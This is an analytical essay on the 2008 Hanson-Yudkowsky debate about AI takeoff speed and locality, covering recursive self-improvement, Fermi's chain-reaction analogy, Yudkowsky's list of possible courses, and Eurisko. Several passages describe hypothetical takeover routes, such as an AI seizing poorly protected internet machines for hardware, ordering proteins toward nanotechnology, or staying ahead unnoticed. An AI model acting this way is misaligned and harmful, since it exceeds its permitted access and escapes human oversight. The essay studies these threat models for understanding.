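# Signs of a Hard Takeoff in the 2008 Hanson-Yudkowsky Debate

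## The 2008 debate and what each side meant by takeoff

The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008, about how artificial intelligence would surpass human ability. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At the time they shared a blog called Overcoming Bias. By Hanson's account, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and would matter more than almost anything before it. They disagreed about how it would arrive. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that within weeks or even hours it would be far ahead of everyone and everything else, an event he called "foom". Hanson also expected an enormous speed-up, but across the whole economy, with many competitors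 advancing together.

The main run of posts began on 12 November, when Hanson described an imaginary company that improves its own tools in secret, and ended in the middle of December. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, contributed two guest posts, and the economist James Miller contributed one. Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a free book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Besides the posts and the authors' comments under them, it contains the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 on how fast an AI's growth could compound. The chapters are in roughly chronological order, but two date from June 2008 and one, placed among the posts of December 2008, dates from 2010. Dai and Crowley, in a wiki entry also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom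 Debate*, place the 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and note that Hanson returned to the subject once more in 2014.

### How fast, and how local

The posts mix two questions. The first is how long an AI takes to go from modest ability to far beyond human ability. In a hard takeoff this happens too fast for people to respond, and in a soft takeoff it takes years or decades. The second is whether the takeoff is local, with one project pulling far ahead of everyone else, or global, with many parties improving side by side and trading the gains.

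Speed is distinct from locality but affects it. If a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and ability doubles every two years, its lead is about 19 per cent. If ability doubles every week, the same six months allow twenty-six doublings, a factor of about 67 million. The first lead is a commercial advantage, while the second is total dominance unless the rival can copy what the leader has found.

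Yudkowsky defined his terms on 1 December, in chapter 33, p. 235. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The AI might start by ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver in seventy-two hours. A clever program that could not act on the world, a "little Einstein" without hands, would not qualify.

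Yudkowsky attributes the rise to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the methods by which it thinks and so becomes better at finding the next improvement. People have improved their tools and knowledge for millennia, but their brains have stayed much the same, whereas an AI could rewrite its own algorithms. Yudkowsky also named other possible causes of a jump. For instance, an AI that was improving only slowly might take over badly defended computers on the internet and gain thousands of times more hardware.

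The weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's definition of takeoff apply only after an AI reaches a critical point. When a figure of twenty orders of magnitude in one week came up near the end of the debate, he corrected it (chapter 53, p. 400). He allowed "some number of years" to push an AI up to the critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude (a hundredfold to a millionfold) between there and nanotechnology, and further gains after that. His view is therefore compatible with years of steady, human-driven progress before the critical point.

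Hanson restated the position in chapter 29 (p. 216) as the claim that a stupid AI makes itself smarter, slowly and quietly at first, then goes from much stupider than people to much smarter in under a week, and can take over the world without warning. He found the rate of growth hardest to believe. A doubling in an hour, for example, would be far faster than earlier growth or than most AI researchers he had talked to expected. Speed mattered to him because such a doubling time is much shorter than the lead one team normally has over another, and shorter than the time others need to react. His doubt about speed was therefore fundamentally a doubt about locality. Yudkowsky took it that way, remarking that most critics attacked the "fast" part of his claim, whereas Hanson attacked the "local" part.

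Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Early in the exchange (chapter 6, p. 26), Hanson put the probability at under 1 per cent and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent. Neither figure is close to certainty that this "foom" will happen.

### Hanson's worldwide jump

Hanson also expected abrupt change. He read history as long stretches of steady growth broken by a few sudden shifts to a faster rate. He listed these shifts as animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago (quoted in chapter 5, p. 22). From their spacing and size, he estimated that another was perhaps overdue. It would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to month. Yudkowsky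 said the economy ordinarily doubles every sixteen years. At one doubling a month, output grows about four-thousandfold in a year.

Three or four jumps are a thin basis for a forecast, and Hanson allowed for this by giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky objected that a trend produced by human minds is little guide to growth produced by something else. He also thought that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the single word "singularity" nearly assumed the conclusion. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), found the forecast unconvincing for similar reasons, arguing that the data set is too small and that Hanson offers too little mechanism to explain why the pattern should hold. Häggström leaned towards Yudkowsky on most points but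 left open who was right. These objections weaken Hanson's dates and rates, but not his more general observation that large speed-ups have happened before, and that farming and industry spread well beyond the people who began them.

Hanson thought the next jump would most likely start with the em, his word for a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software that thought and worked as that person did. (In chapter 15, pp. 88–92, he still calls these emulations "bots"; "em" came up in the comments.) Once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, he wrote, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce a sane and cooperative emulation, but he could not see how that group would be much more than a year ahead of its closest rival. It would then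 have to make the em cheap. Large savings would come easily at first and then with difficulty, mostly through many small improvements, while leaks, regulators and slow customers gave others time to catch up. The winners might become fabulously rich, and a leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but the whole economy would speed up and nobody would own all of it.

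Shulman replied in chapter 16, pp. 107–111, that ems could themselves produce a local takeoff. Once an em costs less to run than an engineer costs to hire, the project can staff itself with copies of its own best engineers, and the only limit left is hardware. He wrote this as a small model. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving ems, *h* the hardware the project owns, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

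ds/dt = h · e(s)

which means that research accumulates as fast as the hardware can run researchers, and their number per machine depends on how much research they have already done. Steady doubling needs *e* to rise with *s* in one particular way, namely in proportion. If *e* rises much more weakly than that, progress slows to a crawl. A project that suddenly gets ten times the hardware sees an immediate explosion of improvement, and Shulman thought a government could arrange that by handing over a large share of its country's server farms. Hanson answered that firms would choose the first people to scan for their earning power, so that the copies would be unlikely to hold together as a loyal bloc, and that projects leak.

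In the comments on ems, Yudkowsky also summed up why speed matters, writing, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed and concluded that most fooms might then be slow and harmless, so anyone who feared a particular one needed to argue why it would be an exception. Miller suggested that the two men were partly talking past each other, since Hanson was describing the period just after ems appear and Yudkowsky a later explosion. Both could be right if the explosion came long after ems appeared.

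The two sides' positions on the two questions are below. "Fast" here means that ability or output doubles in about a month or less, and "slow" means that doubling takes years.

| | Local: one project pulls far ahead | Global: many improve together and trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Yudkowsky's foom; Shulman's em project backed by one government | Hanson's next growth jump, probably begun by ems |
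| **Slow** | One firm outgrows its rivals over decades, which neither man forecast | The present economy |

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected an abrupt transition, but they disagreed about whether it would be concentrated in one project or spread across the economy. They also expected different speeds. Hanson's transition takes a few years to set in, which is abrupt only compared with the economic growth of the past two centuries. By Yudkowsky's standard of weeks or hours, it is a soft takeoff. Even startlingly quick progress in AI does not by itself favour either man's view.

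### The closing statements

Hanson began summing up on 7 December (chapter 46, pp. 352–356). He granted that past trends give reason to watch for a shift, lasting several years, to a worldwide growth rate two or three orders of magnitude higher. He was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's mathematics, arguing that anyone can get growth that runs to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, he said, dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth.

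Hanson then called locality the real sticking point, and reduced it to whether AIs improve mainly through architecture, the general design of a mind or program, or through content, the knowledge and skill it has accumulated. If they improve mainly by accumulating content that developers share, it is hard to picture one project getting far ahead of the others. If design matters more, a series of deep insights might put one far ahead. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it by a factor of about a million. He thought this was nowhere near enough, because he measured an AI by its total capacity to do things, much as one measures an economy. By that measure, he reckoned (chapter 53, p. 401), a system able to take over a world of some ten billion people must be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person. He conceded that evolution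 may well have left large flaws in the brain's design, but said this does not show how quickly anyone will find the improvements.

Yudkowsky's reply of 11 December (chapter 54, pp. 402–408) lists his positions without justifying them. He held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that a well-designed mind would need far less data and computing power than a person does, so one project's own supply would be enough. He also held that past a certain point an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and repeatedly, and does so until it nears the limits of its hardware. He thought an AI would reach that point by the time it could write its own textbook on AI theory, and probably well before.

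Yudkowsky also loosened his definition of "fast". He wrote that the foom did not have to happen in a week, and that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people could see such an AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Allowing two years makes his case depend more on whether one project can stay ahead unnoticed for that long, which is closer to what Hanson had been asking.

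### What can count as a sign

The posts contain three kinds of possible signs, though neither man listed observations that would settle the debate. Some are predictions, such as Hanson's doubling time of a week to a month, or Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement will either stall or explode. Others are conditions that would strengthen or weaken a view. For example, Hanson wrote that a takeover by one AI is less of a worry when manufacturing is less local and surveillance of technology is stronger. The rest are precedents that one man used to test the other's view. Hanson asked why Douglas Engelbart, whose 1960s laboratory built computer tools for building better tools, had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky asked what an observer who had never seen a human would have predicted for the first humans. Using a precedent as a sign requires arguing that the new case resembles the old one.

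Hanson's view is also easier to test than Yudkowsky's, because Hanson gave numbers. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff in advance, so he refused on principle to go beyond statements such as "things should speed up here" (chapter 5, p. 20). The shape of events could prove him wrong, for example if an AI improved itself smoothly to human level and then smoothly past it, but it would be hard to do so with a date or a growth rate.

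Each man also complained that the other had misdescribed him. Yudkowsky did so as early as chapter 10 (p. 53), and later protested that he had never wanted to take over the world. When Yudkowsky attributed a doubling time of six months to Hanson, Hanson replied that he had guessed a week to a month. After sketching Hanson's scenario in chapter 37 (pp. 275–277), Yudkowsky warned that he might have got it wrong and be criticising a straw man, and remarked that Hanson had done the same to him. A sign taken from one man's paraphrase of the other is therefore less reliable than one in the man's own words. For example, Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view in chapter 29 has the AI pass from far below human ability to far above it in under a week, but Yudkowsky replied that this was one entry, though a major one, in a longer list of courses an AI might take.

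## Yudkowsky's test: self-improvement should stall or explode

That longer list is in a post of 3 December 2008, chapter 37 (p. 273) of Hanson and Yudkowsky, and is the closest either man came to writing down a set of signs. In it Yudkowsky named the courses that AI might take and those that, on his analysis, it should not. He had given his reasons over the previous two days, in chapters 33 and 35. He argued that an AI that improves itself will either run out of improvements early or race far ahead of people, and is very unlikely to improve slowly enough for people to follow.

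### Five levels of work

Yudkowsky began with what determines how fast a mind develops (p. 236). The speed depends on how many good improvements are within reach, how much computing power and how many trials the mind can use to look for them, and how well it uses those resources. He called this last factor efficiency, which depends on the mind's design and on what it already knows.

Any solved problem also depends on a long chain of earlier steps. Before engineers could design a bridge, evolution had to produce human brains, people had to come up with the idea of science, and scientists had to work out gravity. Yudkowsky sorted this chain into five levels, though he admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary (pp. 237–238, 247–248).

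| Level | What belongs to it | Its course in human history |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Building the brain or mind itself | Natural selection, pushing with roughly constant strength |
| Cognitive | The algorithms a brain runs, mostly hidden from its owner | Hundreds of millions of years of improvement, then little change in the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Knowing how to find things out, as in science and mathematics | A few great steps that sped up the levels below |
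| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Roughly exponential growth |
| Object | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | Exponential growth, at a rate that rises over the long run |

In a postscript, he took back part of the fourth row. He was fairly sure that output grows exponentially, but less sure that it makes sense to say that knowledge does.

The lower rows contain feedback loops. Farming fed more people, some of whom had time to invent things, and their inventions improved farming. But nothing people discovered went back up and changed the brain's algorithms. An AI's discoveries could change its own. Writing a chess program would be the same job for an AI as for a human programmer. Designing a better way to store and retrieve memories looks just as ordinary, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and begin its next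 job with a better mind, so the work in the bottom row has also become the work in the top row.

People often told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself in this way. He answered that using agriculture to support more inventors differs from rewriting one's own source code, and that people should accept this difference before arguing about how much it matters (p. 240). He thought they overlook it because they can't observe their own brain's algorithms, so they credit knowledge instead. The closest anyone comes to seeing those algorithms vary is comparing a person with a chimpanzee.

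Hanson commented that one can describe any new thing as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar, and that the issue is which description is more useful (p. 251). He said that growth of one kind had opened up new channels for growth before. Yudkowsky replied that none of those earlier cases contained the loop in question, and that extrapolating from them was like extrapolating a bird's flight to heights above the atmosphere.

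### Reinvested interest

To show what a new loop can do, Yudkowsky used a bond that pays $10 a year (pp. 244–245). An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total received, y, is

y = m · t

where t is the time in years and m is the yearly payment. An owner who buys more bonds with each payment earns more every year, because income now depends on how much has built up:

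dy/dt = m · y

Here dy/dt is how fast y grows, and m is now an interest rate. The solution is compound interest, y = e^(mt). A $100 bond earns $300 over thirty years if its owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if its owner reinvests it.

Yudkowsky argued that brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace while natural selection pushed steadily on them, and that progress was exponential or a little faster while human brains, by then almost fixed, worked on knowledge and tools. In both periods something near the top of the chain stayed constant, and in a self-improving AI it no longer would. He therefore saw no reason to expect today's curve to continue, though he did not claim that growth would follow an equation such as dy/dt = e^y, in which y starts at zero and becomes infinite at t = 1. His slogan was that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, is exponential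 now, and it would be odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research (p. 259).

Self-improvement can stall. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code. This makes it perhaps 50 per cent faster, once, and it never improves again. Eurisko, a 1980s AI program that could alter its own rules, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought both programs stalled because they were too weak (pp. 248–249). People had put far more thought into building the programs than the programs could supply themselves, and the programs soon used up the few improvements they could find. He expected any young AI to stall in the same way, so its programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to set off more.

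Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to stall or explode because he thought that feeding a long, uneven chain of processes back into itself exaggerates every irregularity, so the result ends up near zero or very large. Anything in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", an opening he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole" (p. 249). This split does not follow from the bond equation, which gives a smooth curve for any positive m. Yudkowsky did not claim that it did, and he doubted that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI.

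Yudkowsky supported the claim with evolution. Natural selection has no insight and works only through small changes to what already exists, yet it did not slow down as brains got better. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Steeply diminishing returns would have required far larger increases. Since a blind search met no visible barrier on the way to human intelligence, he saw no reason why an intelligent one should.

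Hanson thought this evidence was far too weak. He said the finding would be publishable if it held up, but that journals would want more analysis, and that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to show that natural selection avoids diminishing returns (pp. 292–294). Yudkowsky said he did not know whether anyone had studied the question. A reader also objected that intelligence may have been unusually advantageous for a time in one line of apes, and that only descendants of that line are here to look back and see a smooth path. Both objections leave the facts about brain size intact but make them weaker evidence about the next stage.

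Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. All the curves might change as soon as they pass the part that people know about, or a designer with insight might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had met none (p. 250). The second exception is serious because a designer who understands the problem may make the best improvements first, which evolution cannot do. A middle course between stalling and exploding also does not need a finely tuned law. If growth follows dy/dt = √y, for instance, gains continue forever without exploding, though not necessarily at a pace that suits humans.

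### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky described the two outcomes, stalling and exploding, with the multiplication factor, k, from nuclear physics. In a uranium pile, each atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of further splittings that one splitting causes is k. For a self-improving AI, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to.

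Yudkowsky's example, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), is the first controlled chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team had built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and Fermi had calculated that it would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, he had the last control rod drawn out in steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off, as he had predicted. At 3:25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep rising. It did, doubling every two minutes at k = 1.0006. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for the radiation to double fourteen times, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

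A k of 1.0006 and a k of 0.9994 give almost the same result after one round. After 10,000 rounds, the higher value multiplies the starting amount by about 400, while the lower one shrinks it to about a quarter of one per cent. This is why Yudkowsky thought that small, continuous changes to an AI could suddenly change its course. The pile, for example, behaved very differently with fifty-seven layers than with fifty-six.

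Values below 1 can still be useful. If people keep supplying new improvements, the process settles at 1/(1 − k) times their contribution, so the AI doubles what its makers achieve at k = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at k = 0.9. In either case, progress would not continue for long after the people stopped. A large rise in human researchers' output is therefore compatible with k far below 1. Yudkowsky did not say so, but his analogy suggests that a more informative sign is whether progress continues when the researchers step back.

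When k is above 1, the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's pile took two minutes to double its output because some neutrons emerge only after a delay. In a mass of plutonium that can sustain the reaction without those delayed neutrons, output can double in a tenth of a second at the same k of 1.0006 (p. 285), about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky concluded that people could not count on a warning, since computers already work on a much shorter timescale than human thought. But if each round of self-improvement requires a long experiment or a new computer chip, doublings could be years apart even with k well above 1.

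Yudkowsky called the comparison inexact. Every neutron does the same thing, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to find a new one each time. He thought that, from far enough back, one might still speak of an average k if improvements led to others with some regularity. A reader of Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) objected that an AI's ability to improve itself need not begin a cascade. That is right, because "recursive" describes only the loop, and k can still be below 1.

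### Jumps that need no loop

Yudkowsky did not base his whole case on this loop. He later said that he could be right even if some of the other causes of a jump on his list did not operate (p. 288).

A cascade is a sequence in which one development makes possible another of a different kind. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that something like this separated humans from chimpanzees. Modelling other apes may have helped our ancestors to model themselves, which may have led to language, then politics, and so to stronger selection for cleverness. He offered this as an illustration and admitted that the order of events could not be determined from the fossil record. Farming is a better-documented case. It made regular trade possible, which led to records of debt and then to writing.

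Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. An AI that made such a discovery about intelligence could skip much of the searching that had held it back. In the same post, he suggested that programmers who understand intelligence better than their rivals might also gain a sudden lead.

The search for improvements may also be uneven, with a long run of easy ones followed by hard ones, or the reverse. If so, an AI's progress could speed up or slow down without any change in its method.

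Yudkowsky worked out the case of unused computing power in most detail (pp. 261–264). Suppose an AI on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly protected machines on the internet, or earns enough from a service to rent as much computing as it likes. If ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, those fifty years would become five. Every later improvement to its code would also run on ten thousand times the hardware, so each one would have a larger effect and might lead to more further improvements. That could push k from just below 1 to just above it, much as extra uranium takes a pile over the threshold without changing any law of physics. He excluded programs that are merely stupid, because more hardware does little for a poor method.

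Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also suspected that processor speed had untapped potential. A 2008 chip performed about two billion steps a second, twenty million times the rate of a neuron, which fires about a hundred times a second. Nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking, and a programmer who found out might suddenly speed up an AI's thinking.

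Each of these is a plausible way for progress to jump. Together they make Yudkowsky's view less fragile but also harder to refute, because showing that one jump is impossible doesn't rule out the others. The hardware case is probably the most useful to observers, since they can test it on a real system. If an AI gets a hundred times the computing power and improves itself at nearly the same speed as before, that counts against the hardware case.

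### The textbook threshold

Yudkowsky expected the largest jump to occur once an AI could both edit its own source code and understand AI as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook (p. 268). At that point he expected the AI to take over the whole chain of work that had produced it, and "the real FOOM to occur". He allowed that an AI might get there through a cascade that began when it was much more primitive.

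Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would become able to rewrite the book at around the time its design could handle whatever human minds can handle, but he said he did not trust this guess and had nothing better to go on. He therefore did name this threshold as a sign, but only an imprecise one. Rewriting the book presumably means producing the theory that belongs in it, since an AI could assemble a competent textbook from existing writings without any new idea about intelligence.

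One reader argued that this threshold undermines the "hard" in hard takeoff. If nothing dramatic happens until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning while programmers add one skill after another. Yudkowsky allowed for such years, but the warning's usefulness depends on whether people could tell from an AI's performance how close it was to the threshold. That would be hard to tell during the slow part of a process with k just below 1.

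### The courses he allowed and ruled out

Yudkowsky then set out his list in chapter 37 (pp. 273–276). The table condenses his wording, but he stated each verdict himself.

| Course of events | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|
| Programmers with little or no deep understanding build a mind that is duller than they are but works much faster. Its k exceeds 1, it climbs to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and then shoots up to superintelligence. | Allowed. He called it the major nightmare scenario for how an unfriendly AI could arise. |
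| Programmers with partial understanding build a mind that does many tasks well but cannot handle self-modification or AI theory. They push it up fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. It already uses a great deal of hardware, or gains little from more. | Allowed, but unlikely, and it would count partly against him. |
| Programmers with strong understanding build a mind that changes itself only in ways it can prove correct or at least not catastrophic. Insight speeds it up and the need for precision slows it down. | Allowed. It was the only way he could see to make an AI reliably friendly. |
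| A self-modifying AI of the first kind climbs steeply from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, and then stops for good. | Ruled out. |
| A mostly non-self-modifying AI of the second kind goes on from average human ability to that of a very smart human and then slightly beyond, never understands its own workings, never explodes, and just keeps improving smoothly. | Ruled out. |
| Many specialised AIs, none of them better than a person at everything, trade knowledge and skills. The whole economy speeds up together along an exponential curve with a shorter doubling time. | Ruled out. This was his sketch of what Hanson expected from AI. |

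The second course, a gradual, human-driven sequence that ends at about average human ability, is the most important one for anyone looking for signs. Yudkowsky wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree", because it seemed unlikely to him, even though nothing in his analysis excluded it. This is the plainest admission in the debate that a particular sequence of events would count against his view.

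The fifth course starts the same way, so an observer could not tell an AI on the allowed path from one on the forbidden path until it passed average human ability. Yudkowsky is wrong if the AI climbs smoothly past the best human minds while its makers still do the improving, but not if it stalls, or begins to explode once it can do AI theory. Observers could therefore get a clear answer from the list only late, when a wrong guess could already have done harm.

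The fourth course depends on where self-improvement stalls. Yudkowsky's argument easily allows for a self-improving program that stalls far below human level, as Eurisko did. He ruled out a steep climb that ends near the top of the human range, because nothing in his account makes that a natural stopping point. It seems natural to people mainly because they are at that level themselves. Such a halt would mean either that some barrier lies just there or that the AI had been relying on human knowledge and had exhausted it. He did not discuss the second possibility, which would make the halt less of a coincidence.

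The third course makes a slow rise harder to interpret. Careful builders might hold an AI back while they verify each change, so slow progress could reflect their caution rather than the difficulty of improving minds. An observer could check this, though, because such a project would have to produce proofs about its own system.

Yudkowsky argued against the last course on different grounds. He said that minds of different designs would find it hard to exchange what they have learned, which bears on whether a takeoff is local.

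### Hanson's hockey stick

Hanson answered the next day, in chapter 39 (pp. 298–302), with a comparison to the business plans of the dot-com boom, which were notorious for "hockey stick" sales forecasts that start slowly and then suddenly climb steeply. He imagined a firm that examines many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two groups. In the slow group it loses most of its million-dollar investment, and in the fast group it earns billions. The firm argues that the venture is a good bet even if the chance of the fast group is only 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, since a 0.1 per cent chance of two billion dollars is worth two million. The mistake is treating the range of models as a guide to the world, where very few million-dollar investments ever bring in billions.

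Hanson extended this beyond business to nations and species. They have complicated dynamics too, but few grow a thousandfold, and few accelerate for long. He also read the apparent silence of the universe as a hint that explosive growth is rare. He accepted that the acceleration in human history, which he saw as a series of jumps, was the strongest evidence that such growth can last.

Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would never take off, and said that a good AI design was harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But he argued that, since Microsoft and Google exist, no universal law forbids hockey-stick growth, however many foolish firms have predicted it. This fairly answers the claim that explosions cannot happen, but Hanson had not made that claim. He had argued that being able to construct a model with an explosion in it is little evidence of whether one will occur, and he put the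 burden on Yudkowsky to show why AI belongs with the rare successes.

Yudkowsky then attributed most diminishing returns in human economies to poor incentives, the difficulty of managing large organisations, regulation and taxes, none of which, he argued, should affect a single mind. He asked why anyone should expect diminishing returns at a more basic level. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first, so whatever remains is harder to get, and that this holds for any searcher. Yudkowsky had allowed for this exception three days earlier, when he described a designer who takes the easy gains first. He had also prepared a reply in chapter 35 (p. 267), where he asked why an intelligence that uses up the easy improvements first should run out of them at about human level rather than far above it. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on how much easy improvement remains beyond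 the human brain, and much of the disagreement depends on that.

Hanson also denied that Yudkowsky's loop was new. Standard growth theories include many cases where one kind of growth makes other kinds easier. A larger population contains more inventors, cheaper transport lets industries work on a larger scale, and cheaper information storage lets firms study more of what they do. Yudkowsky defined a recursive process as one with a new loop from its final output back to the design of something near the start of the chain. Hanson responded with the example of transport. Better transport allows a more specialised economy, which supports more specialised transport technology, which improves transport again.

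Hanson is right that this is a loop, and Yudkowsky's wording of his definition hardly excludes it. In Yudkowsky's terms, though, the transport loop stays in the lower rows of the table and doesn't change the engineers' brains. The two cases therefore differ in how far up the chain the loop reaches. Yudkowsky assumed that a loop reaching the top would change the growth curve most, and he supported this with evolutionary history and the bond analogy. Hanson pointed out that ordinary loops have usually led to steady growth in the end.

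### The growth rate nobody estimated

Readers of the original posts made a simpler complaint. They said that everything in the equation dy/dt = m · y depends on m, which Yudkowsky never estimated. One wrote that m can take any value, so no special keyhole separates a fast takeoff from a slow one, and called the choice between stalling and exploding a false one. Another asked how Yudkowsky could say that a law of diminishing returns was unlikely to fit the keyhole when he held that nobody could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers. A somewhat sympathetic commenter under *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* wrote that Yudkowsky had made a change of regime plausible but had no model to quantify it.

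Yudkowsky replied that predicting a path and estimating the size of a target are different tasks. An astronomer who can't predict an asteroid's exact path can still say that the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth is small. By the same reasoning, he argued, the paces that people find comfortable are a small part of all possible paces, so an AI is unlikely to improve at one of them. In his view, people think otherwise because those paces are the only ones they know, just as they are used to temperatures that are rare in the universe.

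The size of the target depends on the range of doubling times one considers possible. If people can follow an AI whose ability doubles in anything from a month to ten years, and every tenfold difference in doubling time gets equal weight, the target covers about 15 per cent of the range from a second to a million years. It covers more than half of the range from a week to a century. Yudkowsky's argument needs the wider range, but he gave no reason for choosing it. One reason to prefer the narrower range is that, as a reader pointed out, the AI will start out at a human pace, because people will build it and improve it for years and it will go on depending on the human economy for parts.

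*Why AI may not foom* (2013), a later post on the community blog LessWrong, estimated how fast an AI would improve itself. On its assumptions, an AI as intelligent as all the world's AI researchers together would make progress at the same speed as they do, and would take decades to double its own intelligence. A commenter objected that human speed is a poor guide because human researchers cannot improve their own minds, so their rate stays constant while the AI's would rise.

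Both points can hold at once. Suppose that the first doubling takes twenty years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first five doublings then take nearly thirty-nine years, and all the rest fit into the next fifteen months. For most of those forty years the process looks like Hanson's world of slow gains, and at the end it looks like Yudkowsky's. An observer could learn little about which of the two lay ahead from the current speed of progress. A better guide would be whether each doubling was shorter than the last, and whether that was still true after allowing for the extra people and machines that went into it.

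## Eurisko and later programs that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky gave an optimising compiler and Eurisko as examples of self-improvement that stalls. Eurisko is the better test, because Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, designed it to find better methods of discovery and apply them to itself. He conceived the program in 1976 and developed it into the early 1980s. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built (quoted in chapter 31, p. 225).

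### Rules that edit rules

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program of Lenat's called AM, for Automated Mathematician. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any concept that had few examples. It altered and combined its concepts, kept those that scored well, and arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). After about 200 discoveries it found little more of value. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that it began defining things like numbers that were both odd and even, and that the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10.

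Lenat concluded that the heuristics fitted numbers badly because he had written them for sets. He could add better ones by hand, but he wanted a program that would find them. *EURISKO* (1983) describes his approach.

Eurisko stored everything as units, which are records with named slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game had slots for its weapon type, its damage and the name of the entry's creator. A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for its conditions and actions, so any heuristic that could alter a concept could also alter a heuristic. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules, but the program later defined one and kept it because rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts.

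Each unit also had a worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 for how useful it had been to the program. Worth depended partly on how little computing time the unit had wasted and how often changes to it had produced useful results. Other things being equal, heuristics with more worth ran first. The energy gun's worth fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing it to other weapons, with little result. A second score, for how good the gun was to have on a ship, fell from 500 to 100 because enough armour made a ship immune to it in simulated battles.

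Eurisko worked through three nested loops. It picked a topic, such as number theory or games, then a task from that topic's agenda, and then the heuristics that might help with the task. An agenda was a ranked list of tasks, each with reasons for trying it. Before starting the top task, Eurisko re-checked those reasons and moved the task down the list if they no longer held. Afterward, it recorded the time and memory used and the results. If a task failed, it usually went back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

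Lenat's clearest example of a rule changing a rule involves a heuristic he called H12 (p. 89). One heuristic recommended generalising any operator that had often worked, and H12 had often worked, so Eurisko put "generalise H12" on an agenda. Another heuristic then replaced AND with OR between the conditions in H12's quick test of whether it might be relevant. The new version passed its quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than the old one and was no faster, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalising the slot that held the quick test. Eurisko followed each new heuristic only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

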